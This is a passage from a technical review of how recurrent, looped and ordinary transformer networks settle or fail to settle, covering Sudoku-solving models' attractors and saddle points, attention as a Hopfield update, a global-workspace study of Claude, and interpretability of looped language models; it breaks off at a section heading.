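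The network's state changes most in the step that solves the puzzle. For puzzles that the attention version solved after step 16, the part of the state that holds the answer changed by 24% of its size in the step before the solution and by 88% in the solving step. In 99.3% of these runs, the change in the solving step was the largest up to that point. Changes then shrank by more than a factor of ten. Earlier steps that altered the grid without solving it changed the state much less, so new digits alone don't explain the large change at the solution.

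At step 16, the working memory was changing by 76% of its size per step on puzzles the model would solve later, compared with 2.5% on puzzles it had already solved. A change of 76% per step is too fast for a state creeping past a single saddle point. Before the burst, the working memory in these TRM runs seems to wander, though speed alone can't show whether it is making progress.

The researchers then measured how much the Jacobian J scales a small error that points along the path the state is following. They divided the change in the state by its length to get a direction d, and defined the gain as ‖Jd‖. The table gives medians for the attention version.

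| Puzzles | Gain along the path, step 16 | Gain along the path, step 512 | Largest gain in any direction, step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Solved in steps 17 to 512 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 27 |
| Never solved | 3.44 | 2.09 | 317 |

All 750 probed states had a largest gain above 1, as did all 750 in the MLP version. A solved state is therefore stable along its own path but still has directions in which errors grow.

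The gain along the path is less informative than it seems. When updates are small, it is roughly the size of one update divided by the size of the previous one, so a gain below 1 shows little beyond the fact that the state is slowing down. The Jacobian also doesn't predict large updates well. If a gain of 2.09 applied at every step, movement would grow more than a thousandfold in ten steps, but the actual movement doesn't grow that much.

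Following the disturbances for longer is a better test. At solved states, the researchers added a tiny error in the direction of greatest stretch. In the attention version, the error grew 24-fold in one step, but after 16 steps it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. This resembles the two-unit example. The direction of greatest stretch lies almost entirely in the answer, but the stretched error lands mostly in the working memory, so by the next step the error no longer points in a direction that stretches much. In the MLP version, the same kind of error grew 6.6-fold and was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps. The margin of error was too wide to tell whether it was dying out. At states that were still computing, errors in every direction tested, even random ones, grew until they were comparable in size to the state itself.

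### Mapping where each starting state leads

A single run shows one path through the landscape. To see more of it, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, ran the same model on the same puzzle from many starting states. These formed a 200 × 200 grid on a random flat slice through the space of starting states. They coloured each point by the number of steps until the decoded answer stopped changing.

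On hard puzzles, these maps were intricate. A tiny change in the starting state could make a run far longer, and magnifying part of a map revealed more structure, as in a fractal. Lai and colleagues found such maps for Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles, across several model designs. Some models' maps became simpler at high magnification, so not all were strictly fractals.

To compare maps, the researchers used basin entropy. They divided each map into small boxes and computed

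−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

for each box, where pᵢ is the share of its points that settle in i steps. A box where every point takes 10 steps scores 0, and a box where half take 10 and half take 50 scores 0.69. Basin entropy is the average over all the boxes, and it rose strongly with the average settling time. Some of this correlation may be automatic, since long runs leave room for more distinct settling times.

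Slow runs took detours past saddle points, and the states near those points decoded to nearly correct answers. These were Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze paths into dead ends. Two runs that start close together can pass on opposite sides of a saddle point, take very different routes and still reach the same solution. Lai and colleagues call this temporary separation transient chaos and measure it with the fast Lyapunov indicator, the widest gap that opens between neighbouring runs. The indicator was higher on puzzles where the model changed its decoded answer more often.

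They also watched the saddle points form while training a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. The arithmetic wrapped round after 2, so each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, and there were 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model had many attractors, most of them wrong answers, and each run moved smoothly to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddle points, and runs began to reach the right answer. The solve rate, the basin entropy and the number of unstable directions all jumped at the same time.

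Before the jump, small errors shrank in every direction. Afterwards, they grew in some directions, but only for the unknowns that need several steps of elimination rather than direct substitution. As the network learned to solve the harder part of the problem, it therefore also became able to move away from wrong answers, and its runs became longer and less predictable.

### Permanent traps and slow escapes

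Ren and Liu found wrong attractors in HRM that could hold the state permanently, whereas Lai and colleagues found saddle points that the state eventually leaves. Much of the difference comes from how they chose their cases. Lai and colleagues dropped any slice where fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final solution, or where more than 1% ran out of steps. This removed most cases of permanent trapping before the analysis began. Their study explains why some successful runs are slow but can't show how many failures are permanent.

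In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of failure among 4,320 Sudokus that a TRM failed to solve even with a budget averaging 6,400 steps per puzzle. In 239 cases, the state had almost stopped at a wrong answer. In 4,073 it was still moving irregularly, and the remaining 8 were periodic or unclear.

The 239 stationary states behave like traps. Their estimated spectral radius had a median of 0.92 and was always below 1, although the estimate passed its convergence check in only 128 cases. The researchers then added random noise to each state, up to the size of the state itself, and ran the model for 64 more steps. They made 16 attempts at each of seven noise levels, and every attempt ended at the same wrong answer.

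Failed runs in which the state kept moving were almost as hard to rescue. When the added noise was as large as the state, only 0.13% of attempts ended at a valid solution, and nearly all returned to the region where the state had been moving. A state can evidently be trapped without ever stopping, and a search for fixed points would miss this kind of trap. But no finite run can prove that a moving state will never escape. Most of the late successes in the 512-step study would have looked like permanent failures if the runs had ended after 16 steps.

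The balance between traps and slow escapes also depends on training. On Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes, a TRM's wrong answers usually stop changing. The training data gives one shortest path per maze, chosen by a consistent procedure even when several exist. Shi and colleagues kept the mazes but replaced each path with a randomly chosen shortest path. The share of mismatched answers that kept changing rose from at most 6% to 53%, but accuracy fell to 53%. So making wrong answers less persistent doesn't make a model better at reaching right ones.

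### Removing a wrong attractor

Changing the input can sometimes free a trapped state when noise can't. Shi and colleagues wrote a tentative digit into an empty cell as though it were a clue, then ran the same model on the altered puzzle. Their full method searches over such digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle. It raised a TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.7% without retraining.

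To see how an extra clue could remove a trap, they blended the two inputs. If e₀ is the network's numerical encoding of the original puzzle and e₁ its encoding of the altered one, the blend is

e(c) = (1 − c)e₀ + c e₁

As c rises from 0 to 1, a wrong attractor can move towards a repelling fixed point, meet it and disappear, as the two fixed points do in the g + x² example. When they meet, one eigenvalue is exactly 1.

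An ordinary numerical search can find such a meeting only approximately, and rounding errors could in principle create a false one. Shi and colleagues therefore used interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain its true value. Each of their certificates proves four things about a small region around the meeting point:

- The region contains a true fixed point with an eigenvalue of exactly 1.
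- All the other eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.
- The two fixed points exist on one side of the critical blend and vanish on the other.
- Every state in the region decodes to a wrong answer.

The calculation was feasible because the models, which solved 4×4 Sudokus, had states of only 256 or 512 numbers, compared with about 99,000 in a full-sized TRM. The researchers tested 376 combinations of model, puzzle and added digit and completed 51 certificates, 42 of them for digits that agree with the solution.

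They then started each model from its old wrong state, with the blend slightly past the critical value. In 31 of those 42 cases the model reached the right answer, in 10 a different wrong answer, and in 1 it kept the same wrong answer. So removing a trap often helps, but the model can settle into another.

The certificates prove that an added clue can remove a wrong attractor in a trained network, but not that this is common. They cover only a small region around each meeting point, and a wrong attractor may still exist at c = 1. In one full-sized Sudoku model, a numerical search followed a wrong attractor until it vanished at about c = 0.70. The same curve of fixed points then doubled back and led to another attractor that gave the same wrong answer and persisted to c = 1.

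Removal of the trap also can't explain most of the recoveries in that full-sized model. For the 239 trapped puzzles, the researchers tried 602 added digits that agreed with the solution. None led to the right answer when the run continued from the trapped state, but 445 did when it restarted from the usual starting state. The trap was usually still there after the digit was added, and the new run avoided it.

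### Does stability analysis reveal the rule?

Stability analysis has revealed how recurrent networks perform at least one task, judging whether a review is positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to do this in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. With no words coming in, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a line. Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along the line, words such as "bad" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. In the network they describe in most detail, the slowest error took about 1,000 words to fade, much longer than the average review of about 175 words. The state's position on the line is therefore a running total of the evidence, and it determines the output. The same account held for four network designs.

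This worked because the arrangement of the fixed points was the memory, and because people already understand running totals. But in a Sudoku solver, each puzzle has its own fixed points. These show where runs end, but not how the digits came to exclude one another.

Different rules can also look identical near a fixed point. The one-variable solver halves small errors near 1, and so does the rule 0.5x + 0.5, whose only fixed point is 1. Measuring small errors near 1 can't distinguish the two rules, but trying more distant starting states can. From −0.5, the solver goes to −1 and the other rule goes to 1. This is a good reason to map basins as well as compute eigenvalues, although different rules can also share the same basins.

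Some of the measurements do give hints about the rule. In the equation-solving model, errors grew only for the unknowns that need several steps of elimination, which suggests where the computation is difficult. A similar test on a Sudoku solver would disturb the part of the state that belongs to one cell and record which other cells respond. Each cell in a 9×9 grid shares a row, column or box with 20 others. If the response were concentrated in those 20 cells, the Jacobian would reflect the rules of Sudoku as well as how fast the network settles.

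## Do ordinary language models compute by settling?

An ordinary language model applies each of its layers once, but it could still settle if each layer carried out one round of adjustment. The main argument for this idea is that the formula for attention is also the update rule of a modern kind of Hopfield network. The match is exact for a single attention step, but there is little evidence that it extends to a whole model.

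### Attention as a Hopfield update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a Hopfield network whose units can take any numerical value. It stores its patterns x₁, x₂, … as the columns of a matrix X. If q is the current state, the update is

q ← X softmax(β Xᵀq)

Here Xᵀq is a list of inner products, which measure how similar the state is to each pattern. The softmax function turns that list into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the average of the patterns with those weights. The number β sets how strongly the average favours the closest pattern. Apart from a constant, the energy is

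E(q) = −(1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·q) + ½ q·q

The first term is low when q is similar to a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit.

To see why the update never raises E, write L(q) for the first term without its minus sign. The gradient of L at q turns out to be X softmax(β Xᵀq), which is the proposed new state. Call it m. Because L curves upwards everywhere, it never falls below its tangent at q, so for any other state q′

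E(q′) ≤ −L(q) − m·(q′ − q) + ½ q′·q′

The right-hand side equals E(q) when q′ = q, and it is lowest when q′ = m. Moving to m therefore lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance moved. All the units can update at once, whereas the classical network may cycle forever unless its units update one at a time.

Suppose that the network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 10, and starts at (0.6, 0.4).

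| Updates | State | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.353 |
| 1 | (0.881, 0.119) | −0.486 |
| 2 | (0.9995, 0.0005) | −0.500 |

Two updates retrieve the first pattern almost perfectly. If β is 1 instead, the same start leads slowly to (0.5, 0.5), the average of both patterns. The network can also settle between similar patterns. With β back at 10, adding a third pattern at (0.96, 0.28), close to the first, moves the end point to about (0.98, 0.14), halfway between the first and third patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state. They also prove that a single update brings the network very close to a pattern that is well separated from the others. This matters because a transformer layer takes only one attention step.

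The update becomes attention when q is a token's query, the vector used to find relevant tokens, and the patterns are the keys, the vectors from other tokens that the query is compared with. Setting β to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and multiplying the result by one more matrix gives the standard formula.

### From one step to a whole model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes a transformer's forward pass as

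hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

where hₙ is the state after layer n and Fₙ contains that layer's attention and MLP. This looks like a repeated update, but F has a subscript because each layer has its own weights. Even if every attention step lowered an energy, each would lower a different one. For example, suppose that one layer stores only the pattern (1, 0) and the next stores only (0, 1), and that each replaces the state as a Hopfield update does. The first layer moves the state to (1, 0) and the second moves it to (0, 1). Both steps go downhill on their own layer's energy, but the second raises the first layer's energy from −0.5 to 0.5.

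For the whole pass to descend one energy, a transformer would have to meet further conditions:

- Every layer must lower the same function of the state. Sharing weights between layers would make this easier, although different weights could also work.
- The MLPs and the steps that rescale each vector must not undo the decrease.
- The vectors that attention adds to the residual stream must point downhill. A Hopfield update moves the state to an average of keys, but a transformer adds an average of separate vectors called values, and nothing in ordinary training makes those lower the energy.
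- Changes to the stored patterns must not raise the energy. In a transformer, the patterns come from the other tokens' vectors, which also change at every layer.

The changing patterns cause a particular problem in GPT-style models, which mask attention so that each token can read only itself and earlier tokens. In plain gradient descent on one energy, if token A affects token B's update, B must affect A's equally. Masking prevents this, so these models can't be doing plain gradient descent on an energy that links their tokens. Each token could descend its own energy, treating the earlier tokens as given, but influence would then run only from earlier tokens to later ones. Some other function of the whole state might still fall at every layer, but we can't assume that it does.

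Even a single attention step leaves out part of the mutual adjustment in a general modern Hopfield network. Such a network can have a second group of units that stand for memories, and the two groups influence each other over time. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes attention as the limiting case in which the memory units adjust instantly.

Ramsauer and colleagues also studied the attention heads of a trained BERT, an early language model without the one-way mask. For each head, they counted how many tokens made up 90% of the attention weight. For many heads in the lower layers, the count was more than half of the tokens, while in the last layers it was typically between 1/32 and 1/8 of them. They conclude that most heads operate in metastable states. But the count measures only how widely a head spreads its attention in one step. In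 the two-pattern example with β = 1, the first update spreads the weight widely, at 0.55 and 0.45, while the state is still moving.

### Do later layers refine an earlier guess?

The idea that layers improve a shared representation instead of building new ones is older than current language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls it the iterative inference hypothesis and traces it to work from 2017 and 2018 on networks in which each layer adds to its input. For support, it cites self-repair, in which later layers correct or compensate for errors in earlier ones.

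*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes this refinement in several open language models, using predictions read from their intermediate layers. In early layers, the top predictions were mostly very common tokens, which the researchers interpret as statistical guesses made before much information from the context is available. Later layers replaced these with tokens that suited the context. When a factual answer was several tokens long, predicting the first token took more layers than predicting the later ones.

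These results show that predictions improve with depth, but improvement doesn't require mutual adjustment. For example, long division of 22 by 7 gives 3, then 3.1, 3.14 and 3.142. The estimate gets better at every step, but each new digit follows from a remainder and the earlier digits don't change. The pattern that Gupta and colleagues found could likewise come from information flowing one way, from the context to the prediction. Showing mutual adjustment would require evidence that the developing prediction also changes how the model represents the context, and that this change then alters the prediction.

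Self-repair is also ambiguous, because it can come from ordinary parts of a circuit, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Repeating some of a trained model's layers is a more direct test. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does this without retraining the model. It applies a chosen range of layers to the hidden state several times, interpolating between states to keep the updates stable. If the state were already close to a stable fixed point of those layers, repeating them should barely move it, and the updates would need little stabilising. A fixed point might still exist, because interpolation can damp an unstable loop without moving its fixed points, but the ordinary single pass wouldn't have reached it. Models trained with repeated layers are a better place to look for settling.

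### A shared workspace without a loop

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a small set of representations in Claude that many later computations can use. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can access. The researchers looked for something with a similar role in a language model, and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

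Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer n, they compute

Jₙ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₙ,t

The matrix Jₙ gives the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at position t on the final layer's vector at position t′, averaged over all t, all t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 varied prompts. Multiplying an activation by Jₙ and applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₙ is the identity matrix.

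Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, but it can also make the lens miss what an activation does in a particular context. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but changing them can redirect the model's reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" internally. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

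Different computations can use the same direction. Replacing the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps were unreliable, though. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

A shared representation can still be part of an ordinary sequence of steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only near the end. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. We would expect this order from a circuit that computes one intermediate result after another.

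An experiment with ambiguous inputs looks more like settling. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation either country would produce alone, and it switched sharply from one to the other as the blend crossed a threshold. For the most ambiguous blends, which country it was closer to depended on the sentence.

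Both basins of attraction and a single steep step would produce this pattern. In the two-pattern Hopfield network with β = 10, one update turns a 60:40 blend into 88:12 and a 70:30 blend into 98:2. A sharp choice therefore doesn't show that there were several rounds of feedback. The boundary also stayed about equally sharp in later layers, so the choice seems to happen within a limited range of layers and then persist.

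Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness causes "ignition", a sudden burst of activity that amplifies and sustains itself. They write that ignition in Claude "remains to be fully demonstrated", but add that the ambiguous-input experiment, which came after their first draft, shows an all-or-none transition. Claude also did somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding another concept in mind, which suggests that the workspace has limited capacity.

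Dehaene and Naccache describe autonomous recurrent activity as "largely absent" and call this a key difference from the brain. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the sharing they found happens within a single forward pass, without loops.

The commentary suggests two partial substitutes for recurrence. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the model takes its own output as input as it writes. The second creates a loop, which a model can use to correct a mistake in its text. But the vectors at earlier positions don't change, so the loop adds new vectors instead of revising one state until its parts agree.

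### Why is a failed circuit analysis weak evidence?

Failing to trace how a language model produced an answer is only weak evidence that the model was settling, because tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Suppose that tracing fails for 75% of computations that don't settle and for all of those that do. A researcher who started with a 10% probability of settling should then raise it to only about 13% after a failure.

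A computation can be hard to trace simply because it uses many neurons at once. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network with 100 inputs, exactly three of which were on at a time. The network had to output, for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, whether both were on. Its one hidden layer had 1,000 neurons, too few to give each pair its own.

In the trained network, the weight from an input to a neuron was usually close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups based on their weights from those two inputs. The table shows each group's output if we ignore the other 98 inputs and give each neuron a constant input of 0.05. Negative totals become zero.

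| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first 0.1 | Only the second 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons.

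Every neuron helps with every pair. The first group has about 560 neurons, so each supplies less than 0.2% of the answer when both inputs are on. A researcher who added up paths one at a time would see a slow rise, which units that support one another can also produce. But this network has no feedback, and a four-row table explains the main idea.

Newgas found dense solutions even when the network had enough neurons to use one per pair. Spreading the computation gives the network more neurons to average over and suits weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. The result shows that training can produce a dense circuit without any settling, though not how common such circuits are in language models, because this is a toy problem with clearly labelled inputs and outputs.

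An analysis can also seem to fail because it finds too many circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible subnetwork and found 85 that each did the task perfectly alone. On average, the neurons in each circuit had about 536 different interpretations as logic gates.

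As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so larger models trained on more tasks may have fewer interpretations for each behaviour than this trend suggests. But none of these networks contained a loop, so disagreement between circuits is not by itself evidence of settling.

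In real language models, different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, the model has to predict D. The researchers used an algorithm that removes connections one at a time if they have little effect on the output. They ran it three times on each model with each of five sets of words, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits.

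In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same word-frequency range. But across the five models, a circuit extracted from one sample of data worked about as well on the other samples. Circuits for rare and common words also differed, but this is weak evidence that the model processes them differently. When the researchers added the connections found for only one range to a shared core, those connections helped with other ranges 81–97% as much as with their own.

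Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Many of the connections common to all five belonged to a known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads attend to the previous token and others use that information to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. The model had a fairly simple mechanism with many interchangeable routes, but a researcher who compared only the diagrams could conclude that it had no stable mechanism.

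How researchers score a circuit can also hide a failure or make a working circuit seem to fail. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components. The second method raised the measured accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of this rules out settling, because units that support one another could also spread a computation widely and leave many subnetworks that work. Evidence for settling would have to show influence in both directions. For example, a researcher could look for a planned rhyme and a topic that the model represents at the same position over several layers. If the two settle together, changing either one should alter the other a few layers later. If the researcher forces them to conflict, later layers should bring them back into agreement. In a circuit that computes the topic first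 and then a rhyme to fit it, influence should run only from the topic to the rhyme.

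## Do looped language models settle, and can their loops be read?

A looped language model applies one block of layers several times before it predicts the next token, which gives it more computation per token without more weights. Each loop uses the same weights, so the model repeats a single update, which could have a fixed point. An ordinary transformer has no such repeated update. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs two layers once, repeats a block of four layers, and then runs two final layers once.

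### Why does the loop need the prompt again?

In Huginn, every loop receives the encoded prompt along with the state from the previous loop. Ouro receives the prompt only once, as its starting state. To see why this matters, let the state be a single number x and the prompt a single number e. With the update

x ← 0.5x + e

every starting state leads to 2e, because the distance to 2e halves with each loop. If the loop starts at e and repeats x ← 0.5x instead, it settles at 0 for every prompt, so it forgets what the prompt was. A loop that receives the prompt only once must keep different prompts apart by itself. It can do this by not shrinking the differences between them, or by having several attractors, as a Hopfield network does.

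Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, measured how repeating the input affects convergence in a small language model. When the loop received the input only as its starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps. When it received the input again at every step, 99.7% did.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, give a partial explanation by writing the update as

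next state = A × state + B × prompt + a nonlinear part

Without the repeated prompt, A is the identity matrix, because layers add their updates to the existing state. Its spectral radius is 1, so the linear part never shrinks an error. Models that re-supply the prompt mix it with the state through a learned matrix, which can lower A's spectral radius. It was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. This analysis leaves out the nonlinear part, which could still prevent settling. It also doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn, because both rescale the state as they run.

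### Which models settle?

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops on maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop. That distance must be zero at loop 128 whatever the model does, so the test of settling is how soon it falls. It fell quickly in Huginn, in a converted Llama model and in Parcae, whose design limits A. The smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting.

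*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models over 6 to 20 loops. It counted a token as settled if the last changes in the token's state were less than a quarter as large as the first.

| Model | Prompt supplied | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo | Every loop | 98–100% |
| LoopUS, which smooths its updates | Once | 98–100% |
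| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | Once | 93–96% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | Once | 10–19% |

So a model can settle without receiving the prompt again, at least by this measure. But a state would also pass if its steps shrank to a fifth of their original size and then stayed that size, even though it would drift forever. The larger Ouro's score therefore doesn't prove that it has a fixed point.

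The evidence is stronger for Huginn, because Wang and Reid changed one word of its prompt partway through a run without changing its current state. In all 30 tests, the model gave the new prompt's answer, even when the swap came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. The one-number loop behaves the same way, since changing e moves the resting point and x follows it. Evidently, each of Huginn's loops computes the result again from the prompt instead of using an early result stored in the state.

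### Layers that keep their roles

A looped model's state can settle from one loop to the next and still change within each loop. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the state and the next halves it. The state settles at 3 at the end of each loop, but it is 6 after the first layer, so it keeps alternating between 6 and 3. Blayney and colleagues call this pattern a cyclic fixed point. If the whole block returns a state to itself, the state after each layer is also the same in every loop, so each layer has its own fixed point.

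Attention patterns stop changing too. With the weights fixed, a layer's attention pattern depends only on the state that enters it, and Blayney and colleagues prove that the pattern can change by at most a constant times the change in that state. Over eight loops, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns drifted when it ran for more loops.

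Within each loop, most of the models also repeated the stages of an ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues scored how widely each layer spread its attention, from 0 if every token attended to just one other to 1 if attention was spread evenly over all the earlier tokens. The scores across a single Ouro loop were much like those across a whole Llama model. The converted Llama kept its original early and late stages outside the loop and repeated the middle ones. Parcae's scores resembled those of a version trained with only one loop. Huginn didn't match any known ordinary model, perhaps because it rescales its state so often.

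These results weaken the idea that a settling network can't have parts with their own functions. Burnston's defence of decomposition allowed a part's function to vary with context, and in a settled loop the context stops varying. But the functions found here are coarse. We can know that a layer spreads its attention widely without knowing what information it collects. Once the state has settled, the layers only reproduce it, so to explain how the model found its answer we have to cover the earlier loops.

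Olszowiec and colleagues tested those earlier loops by comparing where each attention head in the block's last layer attended from one loop to the next. On their scale, 0 means that a head's attention never changes and 1 means that it changes as much as attention differs between two heads. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. About half of the change was common to all the heads, and the heads did not take on new functions in any model. These results are encouraging for circuit analysis, although they cover only one layer per model.

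To test whether stability keeps the stages constant, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, replacing A with a single number ρ. With ρ at 0.25, the stages stayed the same and predictions remained good up to 128 loops. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. Because almost everything else was the same, this is better evidence about the effect of stability than a comparison between Ouro and Huginn, which also differ in their training.

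### One step of an algorithm per loop

Some useful loops reach an answer without settling first. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task whose steps must be done in order. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must report which node it reaches after up to 15 hops from a given start. Training provided no labels for the intermediate nodes.

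At the first learning rate tested, a four-layer block looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer never did. At a lower rate, the ordinary model learned it in four of five runs. Looping therefore made the task easier to learn but wasn't essential.

In most runs of the looped model, probes could decode about one more node after each loop. In the ordinary model, on a four-hop question, probes could decode no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then decoded all four between layers 26 and 30. The looped models adapted to the number of loops available. A model with 16 loops typically finished an eight-hop walk by loop 12, and one with four loops made several hops per loop.

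This looks like an ordinary circuit in which each loop follows one link. Sesodia and colleagues tested this by copying the state at the answer position from a second prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three runs, copying it after the second loop made the model always give the second prompt's answer. But this would also happen if the copied state held only the new starting node. A better test uses a second prompt with a different cycle, so the model has to continue from the copied node along the first prompt's links. The model did so in only one of five runs. The probes show the walk clearly, but the evidence that the model uses each intermediate node is weaker.

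### The state can change what a loop does

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that one loop does not always correspond to one step, even within a single model. They trained two-layer blocks on similar walks and decoded the answer after every loop. A model advanced one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. Once it reached the target, it stayed there during extra loops.

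They then froze a trained block and fitted linear maps, each of which altered the state just before one extra loop. The maps acted on each token separately, so they couldn't look up links themselves. One map made the block advance by one hop in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made the same block advance by two hops in 98.2% of cases.

Whether a model took one hop or two depended largely on attention. When Wu and colleagues copied only the second layer's attention patterns from a two-hop run into a one-hop run, two-hop answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three models that the researchers chose because they already used both kinds of step.

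The result was cleaner for Ouro, which, after some fine-tuning, had to work out who held a letter after eight transfers. It answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with a fitted map and none without one. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the successful runs into the unsuccessful ones produced 248 correct answers.

The map seems to select operations that the block has already learned. Blocks trained to advance one node per loop reached 100% accuracy on one hop but only 13.2% on two, while blocks trained only on the final answer reached 66.5% and 50.5%, respectively. The one-hop map also became less effective when reused, and accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third extra loop.

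An attribution graph, which holds attention patterns fixed, would therefore leave out the reason a loop took two steps instead of one.

### Which loop did the training data affect?

Another way to study a looped model is to ask in which loops each training example influences it. A standard method scores influence by comparing how two examples would change the weights. If both push the weights in the same direction, training on one should improve the answer to the other. In a looped model, the total change to the shared weights is a sum with one term for each loop. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to split the influence score by loop.

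They first applied it to a model that decides whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. On the input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four loops, which led them to look for a cycle in the hidden state. The states formed four clusters that the model visited in order. A lookup table that mapped these clusters to answers was right on every new alternating string and on about 93% of general 40-digit strings. The period of four may come from the input, since the running answer for 0101… repeats every four digits (0, 1, 1, 0). But the table's accuracy on other strings suggests the clusters represent something the model uses more generally.

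On Sudoku, the influence of training puzzles lasted into later loops when the test puzzle was harder, and harder test puzzles also gained more from extra loops. The difficulty of the training puzzles mattered much less. On hard test puzzles, the second half of the run accounted for 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles and 24.3% of the influence of easy ones.

In a 328-million-parameter chat model, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the influence on the answer, whether the model ran for a few loops or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps a hidden count of its loops. Settling would explain the pattern without a counter. If each loop halves a small change to the state, a change in the last loop reaches the answer at full strength, one in the loop before at half strength, and one in the loop before that at a quarter. These strengths correspond to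 the terms of the path series I + J + J² + …, counting back from the last loop. The last loop then accounts for about half of the total, however long the run is. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring how fast small errors shrink and checking whether influence declines at the same rate.

### When training makes the loop unnecessary

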